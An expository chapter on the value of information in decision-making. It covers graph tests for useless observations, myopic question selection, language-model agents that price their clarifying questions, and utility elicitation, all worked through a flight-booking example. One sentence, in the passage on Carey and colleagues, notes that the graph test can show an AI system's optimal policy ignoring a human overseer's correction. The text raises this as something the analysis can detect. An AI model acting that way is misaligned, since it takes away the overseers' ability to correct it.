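A designer can sometimes tell that an observation is worthless before supplying any numbers. The test uses d-separation, a way to tell from a graph whether one node can carry information about another. The designer checks every path between the two nodes, including paths that run against the arrows. If two arrows on a path both point into the same node, that node blocks the path unless the agent knows its value or the value of something downstream of it. Any other node along the path blocks it if the agent knows that node's value. Two nodes are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and d-connected otherwise.

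Everitt and colleagues consider a single decision and an observation that is not downstream of it. They prove that the observation can be valuable exactly when it is d-connected to a utility node that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. In their example of a program that recommends calories from a step count, observing physical activity can be valuable because activity directly affects fitness. An estimate of walking distance calculated only from the step count can't be valuable, because every path from the estimate to fitness runs through the step count, which the program already observes.

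An observation can also become useful in combination with another. Suppose the forecaster's computer sometimes breaks down. Whether it is working gives no information about a disruption, so this fact is useless to a program without the forecast. But the computer and the disruption both have arrows pointing to the forecast. Once the program sees the forecast, the path between them opens, and checking the computer can be useful because it helps the program judge whether to trust the forecast.

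Passing the test means only that the observation would be valuable for some choice of probabilities and utilities. The 60 percent forecast passes but is worth nothing to this traveller. To prove that suitable probabilities and utilities always exist, Everitt and colleagues build an example in which the observation reveals a coin toss and the agent gets 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. The agent expects 1 with the observation and 0.5 without it. If arrows meet head to head along the path, the example uses several coins, and each meeting point shows only whether its two neighbours match. The agent then needs all of these clues and the observation to work out the toss it must match.

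The test has uses beyond saving computation. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) consider a recruiter who wants candidates to get hired. The recruiter gains nothing from knowing a candidate's gender if it influences hiring only through the recruiter's choice, but may do best by treating men and women differently if it also influences hiring directly. The test can also show that an AI system has an optimal policy that ignores a correction from a human overseer.

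### Several decisions

With several decisions, removing one useless information arc can make another useless, so a program has to repeat the test until every remaining arc passes. Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved that the arcs it removes are worthless. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved the converse for soluble diagrams, whose decisions a program can settle one at a time. In these diagrams, if an arc from a chance node remains at the end, observing that node is valuable for some choice of probabilities and utilities.

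The proof is harder for several decisions than for one because information available at a later decision can make the same information unnecessary at an earlier one. Suppose an agent should copy a coin toss at its first decision and pass the copy on at its second. If the agent can also observe the coin at the second decision, it can report the toss directly, so it doesn't need to observe the coin at the first. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by adding a separate reward that the agent can earn at the second decision only by passing on the first decision's output.

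Their result doesn't cover memories of the agent's own decisions. For the traveller who wants the same airline both ways, an arc from the outbound booking to the return booking passes the test but is worthless, because the program can decide in advance to book airline A both times. A remembered decision can still be valuable if it carries information that the agent has since forgotten. In an example from Carey and colleagues, the agent sees a coin before its first decision. At its second decision, it sees only the first decision and must name the coin's result. The agent can use its first decision to record the result. Remembering that decision is worth 0.5, since without it the agent can only guess.

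The diagram in this example is insoluble, because whoever makes the second decision can't interpret the note without knowing the policy that produced it. No test is known to be complete for insoluble diagrams. Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim proposed one in 2020 that correctly identifies some worthless observations but may miss others. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is necessary, in the sense that if the condition fails throughout a diagram whose observations all pass the basic tests, each of those observations can be valuable. They leave open whether the other conditions are necessary.

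### The largest possible value

A designer may have to decide what an agent can observe before knowing its utilities, for example when writing a privacy rule. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the value of information as the largest ratio, over all nonnegative payoffs, of the best expected payoff with the information to the best without it. A small value guarantees that the information can't help the agent much, whichever of these payoffs it has.

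In their example, a used car is equally likely to be good or a lemon, and a buyer can have it inspected. Suppose the buyer gets 1 for buying a good car or refusing a lemon, and 0 otherwise. The inspection raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, a ratio of 2. No other payoffs give a higher ratio, because either always buying or always refusing earns at least half of what an informed buyer would earn. The flight has the same structure, so perfect foresight about the disruption also has a value of 2 by this measure. With the traveller's actual utilities, the ratio is only 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21.

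Adding a constant to every payoff changes this ratio but not the difference in expected utility. The ratio is therefore better suited to money or numbers of successes, which have a natural zero, than to utilities, which don't.

We can find the largest ratio by drawing a graph for each strategy that uses the extra information. The graph has a node for each outcome the strategy can reach, and an edge joins two nodes if no strategy without the information could reach both. We then assign payoffs, scaled by the outcomes' probabilities, so that no uninformed strategy can collect more than 1 in total. The informed strategy collects all of them, and the largest total it can get is the graph's fractional chromatic number. The value of the information is the highest such number across all informed strategies.

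Berker and colleagues prove that, for an agent with perfect recall, the largest factor by which perfect information can multiply the expected payoff is the size of the largest group of outcomes that all conflict with one another, so it is always a whole number. If there are five possible states and a different ticket is best in each, the factor can be five. When an agent's memory is restored instead, the factor can be a fraction. For example, suppose five outcomes form a ring, each conflicts with its two neighbours, and each pays one half. A forgetful agent can reach at most two of them and gets at most 1, while an agent that remembers can reach all five and gets 5/2.

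Deciding whether perfect information is worth at least a given number is NP-complete. Berker and colleagues prove this by reducing a known hard problem to it, that of choosing a fixed number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate that is more than about 63 percent of the true value. The problem becomes manageable if the agent never has more than a few situations it can't tell apart. The same question about the value of memory belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe are even harder.

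The difficulty with perfect information comes from searching over all possible payoffs. If the designer knows the payoffs and the whole decision tree, and the agent has perfect recall, a program can quickly work backwards through the tree, once with the information and once without, and compare the results. Knowing the payoffs helps less with the value of memory, because the program must still find the forgetful agent's best strategy. Berker and colleagues proved in 2024 that computing this value is NP-hard even for a single agent with known payoffs.

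## When should an agent ask or look, and when should it act?

An agent can often make several observations before it acts, choosing each one after seeing the results of the others. The usual rule is to value each available observation as if it were the last one before acting, subtract its cost, and make the one with the highest net value. The agent then updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation until no observation has a positive net value, at which point it acts. Decision analysts call this rule myopic because the agent looks only one observation ahead.

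Suppose the booking program can buy the 80 percent forecast at a cost of 0.03 in utility, or a perfect one for 0.12. The forecasts are worth 0.07 and 0.15, which leaves net values of 0.04 and 0.03, so the program buys the 80 percent forecast. If it predicts no disruption, the chance of a disruption falls to 0.2, and a perfect forecast would now be worth 0.10. If it predicts a disruption, the chance rises to 0.8, and a perfect forecast would be worth 0.06. Both values are below the 0.12 cost, so the program stops looking and books.

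Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013; first published in 1991) point out in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that the rule values each observation as if the agent will act straight afterwards, yet lets the agent keep observing.

### Clues that are worthless alone

Suppose a strike will close one of the two terminals at the connecting airport, and will disrupt the trip only if the connecting flight uses that terminal. The program doesn't know which terminal will close or which one the flight uses, and considers all four combinations equally likely. Learning either fact alone leaves the chance of a disruption at 0.5, so neither is worth anything by itself. Together they give the program perfect foresight, which is worth 0.15. If finding out each fact lowers utility by 0.03, finding out both would bring a net gain of 0.09. But the myopic rule gives each fact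 a net value of −0.03, so the program buys the direct ticket without asking.

Weak evidence causes the same problem in a milder form. A single forecast that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing to the program. Suppose two such forecasts are available and their errors are independent. Both predict no disruption 26 percent of the time, and the connecting flight is then worth about 0.754, which is 0.054 more than the direct one. The pair is therefore worth 0.26 × 0.054, or 0.014. If each forecast costs 0.005, the best plan is to buy one and then buy the other only if the first is favourable. This plan costs 0.0075 on average, for a net gain of 0.0065. A myopic program misses this gain because it never buys the first forecast.

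It isn't clear how often this matters in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which myopia did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. They also cite a proof that the myopic rule is optimal if utility is linear and each hypothesis determines the evidence exactly. The rule is most dangerous when the agent would change its mind only if several weak or interlocking clues agreed.

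### Looking further ahead

An exact solution would consider every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. Heckerman and colleagues propose a shortcut for cases where no single observation is worth its cost. The program ranks the observations by net value, then calculates the value of the first two together, the first three together, and so on. If any of these groups is worth more than it costs, the program makes the first observation on the list and starts again. With ten possible observations, it evaluates at most ten groups in each round instead of all 1,023 possible groups.

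Valuing a large group of clues is also difficult, because n yes-or-no clues have 2ⁿ combinations of results. Heckerman and colleagues avoid listing them by using the weight of evidence, the logarithm of how many times more likely a result is under one hypothesis than under the other. If the clues are independent given the hypothesis, their weights can be added, and the program changes its decision when the total passes a threshold. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent weights is roughly normally distributed, so the program needs only its mean and variance to estimate the chance that it passes the threshold.

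Each 60 percent forecast has a weight of about 0.405 for or against a disruption. The program should buy the connecting ticket if the total weight against a disruption is above ln(5/3), or about 0.51. For ten forecasts, the normal approximation gives a value of 0.0526, close to the exact 0.0534.

The method has two main restrictions. It handles only two hypotheses and two options, so a program choosing among many diseases might have to reduce the question to whether a disease is benign or malignant. The clues must also be independent of each other given the hypothesis, or fall into groups that are independent of each other given the hypothesis. The two facts about terminals are not independent in this way, so the program would have to treat them as a single clue.

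When an agent makes several decisions in sequence, it may also need to know how much more an observation is worth now than later. In *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams*, Dittmer and Jensen (2013; first published in 1997) calculate this with one strong junction tree, the structure for solving influence diagrams described earlier. They start from the tree for the later observation and add the observed variable to every group on the path back to the earlier decision. The program can then eliminate the variable at either point, so the same tree gives the expected utility of observing it early and late. This avoids building a second tree, though a variable with five values can make the tree almost five times as large. The variable must not depend on the earlier decision. For example, a farmer deciding in April whether to spray can't first look at the fungus in May, because spraying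 affects it. Dittmer and Jensen consider only one extra observation at a time, so their method would also miss the value of the two terminal facts.

### Where the best selection is tractable

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, show that a program can find the exact best set of observations if the uncertain quantities form a chain. For example, the temperature in a room each hour may depend directly only on the temperatures in the hour before and the hour after. Once a sensor has measured the noon temperature, the morning readings no longer help predict the afternoon temperatures, so the problem splits into two smaller ones. The program solves the shortest stretches first and combines the results to solve longer ones. Choosing 12 hours out of 24 this way takes roughly 30,000 calculations, while checking every possible set would mean comparing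 2.7 million of them.

The same approach finds the best conditional plan, in which each reading determines when to take the next. It also works for trees with few leaves. In every case, the total reward must be a sum with one term for each quantity.

Slightly more complicated problems are much harder. If many different clues depend on one hypothesis, just calculating the value of a set of clues is #P-complete, or as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within any fixed factor of the true value. This is consistent with the success of the normal approximation, because an estimate with a small absolute error can still be many times too large when the true value is close to zero. The absolute error usually matters more when an agent only needs to decide whether a clue is worth getting.

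Choosing the best set is even harder. Krause and Guestrin prove that it is NP^PP-complete for two sensors whose readings affect each other. Researchers believe this class is significantly harder than NP.

Most programs therefore choose greedily, adding whichever observation helps most at each step. If observations had diminishing returns, this method would guarantee at least 63 percent of the best possible value. But the value of information doesn't always have diminishing returns. For example, the first 60 percent forecast adds nothing and the second adds 0.014.

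In Krause and Guestrin's experiments, greedy selection was often close to the best. For temperature readings, the optimal method reduced uncertainty by several percent more than greedy selection when it could use less than about half of the available times. The gap was larger when the task was to locate the boundaries of certain DNA regions by asking an expert. Six optimally chosen questions led to 25 percent fewer errors than six greedy ones. Another experiment used utilities for energy and comfort to control a building's lights, and one reading per sensor each day brought nearly as much utility as ten.

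### Thinking as an observation

Calculating for longer can also improve a decision, because real programs have to work out what follows from their information. An ideal Bayesian agent would already know this and gain nothing from more calculation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an observation with a cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved. The agent stops thinking and acts when no computation has a positive value.

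Suppose the booking program already has the weather data but has not run the model that would turn them into an 80 percent forecast. Running the model takes ten minutes, and there is a 10 percent chance that the last direct seat will sell out in that time, leaving only the connecting flight. The expected utility of running the model first is 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.753, compared with 0.70 for booking immediately, so the program should run it. If the chance of a sell-out were above about 41 percent, booking immediately would be better.

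Finding the best sequence of computations is usually intractable, and the search itself takes time. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), some reasoning about what to compute can still work better than doing none or trying to find the best sequence. The paper reports that Nicholas Hay and others used the myopic rule to outperform planners that did no such reasoning. The rule has the same weakness here as before, since the first half of a calculation may change nothing until the second half is done.

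### Language models that price their questions

A person who asks a language model to book a flight to London may leave out the budget, the preferred time and whether a stopover is acceptable. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the myopic rule to such requests, using the language model to supply the probabilities:

1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
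2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts what the user would answer under each possibility, which gives a probability for every answer.
4. For each answer, it estimates the probabilities from step 1 again, as if the user had replied that way, and the program finds the best action's expected utility.
5. The program averages these utilities and subtracts both the expected utility of acting now and the cost of a question. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

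The fourth step departs from Bayes' rule. In a Bayesian calculation, the probabilities after each possible answer average out to the current ones, but a language model's estimates need not. If the booking program's model lowered the chance of a disruption from 0.5 to 0.2 after either answer to some question, the question would seem to be worth 0.14 even though its answer made no difference.

Dong and colleagues tested the method in four domains:

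- guessing which of 100 animals someone has in mind, for 1 point
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, for 10 points
- predicting which of three flights a traveller will prefer, after seeing five earlier choices
- buying a product from a simulated online shop, after the researchers had removed details such as size or colour from the request.

They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when it knew enough, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The new method needed no tuning, and by their count it matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had picked the best number of questions or threshold for each condition. On the flights task, GPT-4.1 asked 1.5 questions on average with the new method and did as well as when it always asked four.

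The method also takes the stakes into account, unlike a confidence threshold. In one of two examples with the same cost per question, it stopped after eight questions about an animal, when the model was only 55 percent confident. In the other, a medical case, the model was 90 percent confident in a wrong diagnosis after nine questions. The method kept asking because a mistake would be serious, and the model changed its diagnosis.

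The results are weaker when questions are expensive. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and medical tasks combined:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

With accurate probabilities, the myopic rule can't do worse on average than acting at once, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The loss at a cost of 0.20 therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues did find the model's probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals. The lead at 0.05 is also uncertain, since another set of results in the same paper puts it at only 0.26 (4.05 against 3.79). Both models they tested date from 2025.

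### Do agents ask about what matters?

In November 2026, Tang, Fan and colleagues tested newer models in *From Questions to Decisions* with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and incomplete records. An operator knows several more facts, for example that one driver must be back by 10:00, but answers only specific questions, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. The agent knows that its first plan will count, and may revise it twice if the operator rejects it.

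Optimisation software, called a solver, works out exactly how much almost every hidden fact is worth. A plan's loss is 0 if it is optimal, 1 if it is impossible to carry out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the optimum, up to 1. For a hidden fact h, let ℓ₀(x) be the loss of plan x if h is false and ℓ₁(x) its loss if h is true. The price of not knowing h is its minimax regret,

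min(x) max[ℓ₀(x), ℓ₁(x)],

which is the loss of the safest plan in its worse case.

Regret differs from the value of information because it doesn't use probabilities. In the flight example, the connecting ticket loses 0.5 in utility if there is a disruption, and the direct ticket loses 0.3 if there isn't, so the regret is 0.3. Perfect foresight is worth 0.15 when the chance of a disruption is 0.5 and only 0.005 when it is 0.01, but the regret stays the same. Ask2Decide may therefore place a high value on facts that an agent could reasonably consider too unlikely to ask about.

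A regret of zero is easier to interpret, because it means one plan is best whether or not the fact is true. Tang and colleagues use such facts as controls. Most of their tasks pair facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts, called twins, that don't. Learning a fact may be worth nothing even if the fact lowers profit. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, so an agent should ask about it.

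The worth of a fact can also depend on which others the agent knows. In one task, an agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles:

| Hidden fact | Regret if the agent knows only the records | Regret if it knows all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 (a twin) | 0 | 0 |

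A myopic agent starting from the records would not ask about the ride limit, just as the booking program did not ask about either terminal. It would ask about vehicle 1 first, although that fact hardly matters once the others are known.

Tang and colleagues report that when some facts were hidden, 58 to 98 percent of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out. When the models got every fact at the start, the figure was 5 to 28 percent. (The paper's average losses imply slightly lower figures for this second case, of at most 2 to 26 percent.) The models could solve most of the problems when they had the facts, but they often failed to find those facts themselves.

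| Model | Questions per task | First plans that were impossible | Facts uncovered that mattered | Twins uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the twins. This slight preference for the facts that mattered is uncertain, because Tang and colleagues ran each task only once per model and the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap. The preference disappeared on the 17 largest tasks for which the solver could prove the best plan. There, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but uncovered 37 percent of the facts that mattered and 39 percent of the twins.

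The agents also had access to a solver, which they could have used to choose better questions. Before asking when a vehicle must be back, an agent could solve the problem with an earlier return time and see whether its plan changed. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions by regret in this way. The agent would still have to think of the possible facts and test some of them in combination.

Poor questioning is hard to see when agents are scored after revising their plans. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans. How much agents learn from a rejection also depends on who is answering. In 79 sessions with human operators, 43 percent of the replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary simulated operator. Tang and colleagues therefore tested the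 models with a simulated operator adjusted to resemble people, which left out the correcting fact in 48 percent of replies.

### Training models to ask

Another approach is to train a model to ask better questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question by how much its answer raises the probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal. This increased the success rate of customer-service agents by 3.7 percent and added only 0.3 steps per task on average. However, the reward measures how much a question reduces uncertainty about the goal, not how much it improves the decision, so it could favour a question whose answer wouldn't change the plan as much as one whose answer would.

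*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) also trains a model to recognise whether it should ask. Before training, a small model given the option to ask about questions on financial tables did so for 41 percent of the clear questions and 33 percent of the ambiguous ones. The training penalised asking about clear questions and not asking about ambiguous ones. Afterwards, the model asked about 26 percent of the clear questions and 87 percent of the ambiguous ones. This training needs examples that people have already labelled as clear or ambiguous.

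### How long can a question wait?

A forecast that arrives after the booking is worth nothing. In a long task, the agent commits itself gradually, so the value of an answer may fade instead of vanishing at once. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing a detail from a task and supplying it after the agent had completed a set share of the usual number of steps. They used four models from late 2025 and 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on two of them, MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair:

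| Missing detail | Known from the start | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (tools) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, such as a data source (tools) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal (code) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input (code) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint (code) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

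In the tool tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30 percent of the way through, when the success rate was 0.50. The value of learning a missing input faded more slowly. Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in their own code tasks, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints all gave better results than no answer. This may be because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can undo actions taken with other tools.

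In the tool tasks, agents told about the inputs 90 percent of the way through did worse than agents never told, although an ideal agent could ignore a late answer. The gap may be due to chance, since it comes from only 28 task-model pairs, or the interruption may have distracted the agents.

Gulati and colleagues also let three of the models ask whenever they liked, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These sessions used the third benchmark, a simulated company. Its tasks were so hard that the timing of an answer made little difference, so we can't tell from these sessions how much the models lost by asking late. Claude succeeded in 11 percent and GPT-5.2 in 3 percent, even though GPT-5.2 asked more often and earlier.

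## What should an agent do when it is unsure of the utility function?

So far the booking program has treated the traveller's two measured utilities, 0.7 and 0.2, as exact. If the first were really below 0.6, the program should buy the connecting ticket instead of the direct one. An error of that size is quite possible, because people's answers about gambles depend on how the question is asked.

### One person, two answers

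The classic demonstration is by Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with nearly the same expected value, such as these:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | $4 (99%) | $1 (1%) | $3.95 |
| Long shot | $16 (33%) | $2 (67%) | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, but in 83 percent of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. When students had chosen the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safer bet only about 6 percent of the time.

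No utility function can explain this pattern, because the bet with the higher expected utility must also have the higher certainty equivalent. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, while people who choose have no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this: larger prizes raised the prices of the long shots but didn't affect choices, and larger losses affected choices but not prices.

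Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money, answered every question three times, and heard their earlier answers before giving the final one. They still reversed in 56 percent of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet.

The standard gamble has a similar problem. The program asked which probability makes a gamble as good as a sure outcome. When the outcomes are sums of money, an analyst can instead fix the probability and ask which sure sum is as good as the gamble (the certainty equivalent). *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* found serious inconsistencies between the two methods in each of four experiments. The preferred explanation there is that people who adjust a probability treat the sure outcome as already theirs, so they see the gamble as a possible gain or loss and become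 more cautious. The traveller may therefore have demanded too high a chance of the best outcome, which would make 0.7 too high.

*Lottery Equivalents* proposes comparing lotteries with other lotteries, since sure outcomes seem to cause much of the trouble. For example, the program could ask what chance of a cheap, on-time flight is as good as a 50 percent chance of an expensive, on-time one, with the worst outcome otherwise in both cases. If the expensive flight's utility is 0.7, the traveller should answer 35 percent. If the answer is 28 percent, the utility is 0.56 and the program should buy the other ticket.

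### Averaging over possible utilities

The agent can treat the utilities as uncertain quantities, like the weather. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) start with a probability distribution over utility functions, perhaps based on other people's answers, and update it after each answer from the user.

Suppose the program has asked only its first two questions about the expensive, on-time outcome. The traveller preferred that outcome to a 50 percent chance of the best one but would give it up for a 90 percent chance, so its utility, x, is between 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose also that the program already knows that a cheap, late flight has a utility of 0.2. The direct flight is then worth x and the connecting flight is worth 0.6.

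If the program considers every value of x in this range equally likely, the average is 0.7, so it buys the direct ticket. Expected utility is a weighted sum of the outcomes' utilities, so the program can replace each uncertain utility with its average and solve the influence diagram as usual. However, averaging utility functions means comparing them, so the result depends on the convention that each runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

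The program can also calculate whether another question is worth asking. Asking whether x is above 0.7 would halve the range but is worth nothing, because even if x is below 0.7, its average is 0.6, which only ties with the connecting flight. Asking whether x is above 0.6 is better. There is a one in four chance that x is below 0.6, where it averages 0.55 and switching to the connecting flight gains 0.05. The question is therefore worth 0.0125, and after it no further question about x can improve the decision. Chajewska and colleagues prove that when the utilities are independent, the most valuable question about an outcome is always at a point where two strategies are equally good.

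They tested the method with utilities that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis. The tests can detect Down's syndrome but increase the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about each. The model had 108 outcomes, yet the program needed few questions before its expected loss fell below a chosen threshold:

| Threshold | Average number of questions | Average loss in utility | Worst loss |
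|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The ranges cover mothers of different ages. The questions were also fairly easy, because their probabilities were usually far from the woman's indifference point. But the program took the simulated patients' answers from the recorded utilities, so the patients never contradicted themselves. If the original interviews distorted the women's preferences, the program would reproduce the distortion.

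This method is myopic. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* instead treats the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden state is the person's utility function. The program can plan a series of questions and weigh the burden of asking them against the improvement in the decision. It doesn't need to ask about outcomes that can't occur, such as the expensive, late flight.

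### Minimising the largest regret

A program may have no good basis for a probability distribution. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, use only the set C of utility functions that are consistent with the answers so far. The regret of decision d under utility function u is how much worse it is than the best decision:

R(d, u) = max(d′) EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u).

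Tang and colleagues used minimax regret to measure the value of learning hidden facts. Here the program uses it to choose the decision whose largest regret over all utility functions u in C is smallest.

For the two flights, the direct ticket's regret is largest when x is 0.5, and the connecting ticket's is largest when x is 0.9:

| Ticket | Average utility if all values of x are equally likely | Largest regret |
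|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Connecting | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Both methods choose the direct ticket. They disagree when x is probably low. Suppose 90 percent of similar travellers have an x spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6, and the other 10 percent have an x spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9. The average x falls to 0.57, so the Bayesian program buys the connecting ticket. The minimax program ignores these proportions and still buys the direct one. If the proportions are right, the minimax program loses 0.045 on average compared with always buying the better ticket, while the Bayesian program loses only 0.015. But if the traveller's x is 0.9, the Bayesian program loses 0.3.

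Minimax regret also has an odd property. Its choice between two options can depend on a third option that it rejects. Suppose the program is unsure which of two sets of utilities the traveller has, and a train becomes available:

| Option | First utilities | Second utilities | Largest regret without the train | Largest regret with the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
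| Connecting flight | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Train | 0.80 | 0.40 | | 0.25 |

The program buys the direct flight if the train is available and the connecting flight if it isn't. A Bayesian program that considered the two sets equally likely would buy the connecting flight in both cases.

In return, minimax regret guarantees a limit on the agent's regret. Wang and Boutilier tested it on simulated travellers choosing among 20 flights, with possible delays, missed connections and lost hotel rooms, and on a bidding problem. In a small version of the bidding problem, the guaranteed limit fell below 0.1 on average within 20 questions, and the actual regret was close to zero by then.

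The choice of questions mattered a great deal. A program that picked the question with the best worst-case answer got stuck after at most five questions, because every remaining question had some possible answer that wouldn't help. The successful version assumed a probability distribution, but used it only to choose questions, not to make the final decision. If the distribution is wrong, the program may need more questions, but the guarantee still holds.

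The guarantee depends on correct answers. If the traveller wrongly answers that x is below 0.6, the program rules out the true utility, calculates that its regret is zero and buys the wrong ticket. A Bayesian program can allow for some chance that each answer is mistaken. This is a considerable advantage because people's answers shift easily, but the designer needs some idea of how often they shift.

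### Can a language model answer for the person?

To avoid tiring the traveller, a program could give a language model a description of the traveller's preferences and ask it the questions instead. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers are consistent with each other. The study used three written descriptions of preferences for each of three kinds of item (flights, apartments and hotels). It used 300 queries and asked each of six models every query 15 times.

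In some queries, the model had to estimate the most that the person would pay for one item. In others, it was given two items with prices and had to estimate how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally good. Suppose a model estimates that the traveller would pay at most $500 for a direct flight and $350 for a connecting one, and the tickets cost $400 and $200. The connecting flight then leaves the traveller $50 better off than the direct one, so when the model compares the two offers, it should answer that the connecting ticket could cost $50 more. If it answers that the connecting ticket must become $20 cheaper, the two methods lead to opposite choices.

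Ford and colleagues tried to fit the average answers with a single dollar value for each item, without assuming anything about how the item's features combine. They used a separate set of values for each model and description. For every model, they could reject the claim that such values fit all nine descriptions. Five models failed on each of the nine, and Qwen 3.6 failed on four. The table shows how often the two ways of asking disagreed by more than chance would explain, how often they clearly favoured opposite offers, and the typical error of the best-fitting values as a percentage of price:

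| Model | Disagreed | Reversed the choice | Error for flights | Error for hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 4.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 44.9% |

A low rate of disagreement in this table doesn't necessarily mean that a model is consistent. Qwen has the lowest rate but the largest error for hotels, perhaps because its answers varied so much between calls that fewer differences could be distinguished from noise. The reversal percentages also come from only 48 comparisons per model, so 2.1 percent is a single reversal.

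The models did somewhat better when all the questions were comparisons. Ford and colleagues checked whether a direct comparison of two offers matched the sum of two smaller steps between them. The two differed in 6.2 to 68.8 percent of cases, but led to opposite choices in at most 4.2 percent.

The study has no human data, so it can't show whether the models are less consistent than people, or which of a model's two answers is closer to what the person wants. Reversals were far more common in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, but the two researchers had picked bets likely to produce them. Ford and colleagues also note that they wrote the descriptions themselves, used one wording for each kind of question, and made each call separately rather than as part of a conversation. Their test assumes that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price, which may be wrong for someone on a tight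 budget. They recommend checking a model's judgements against those of real people where possible.

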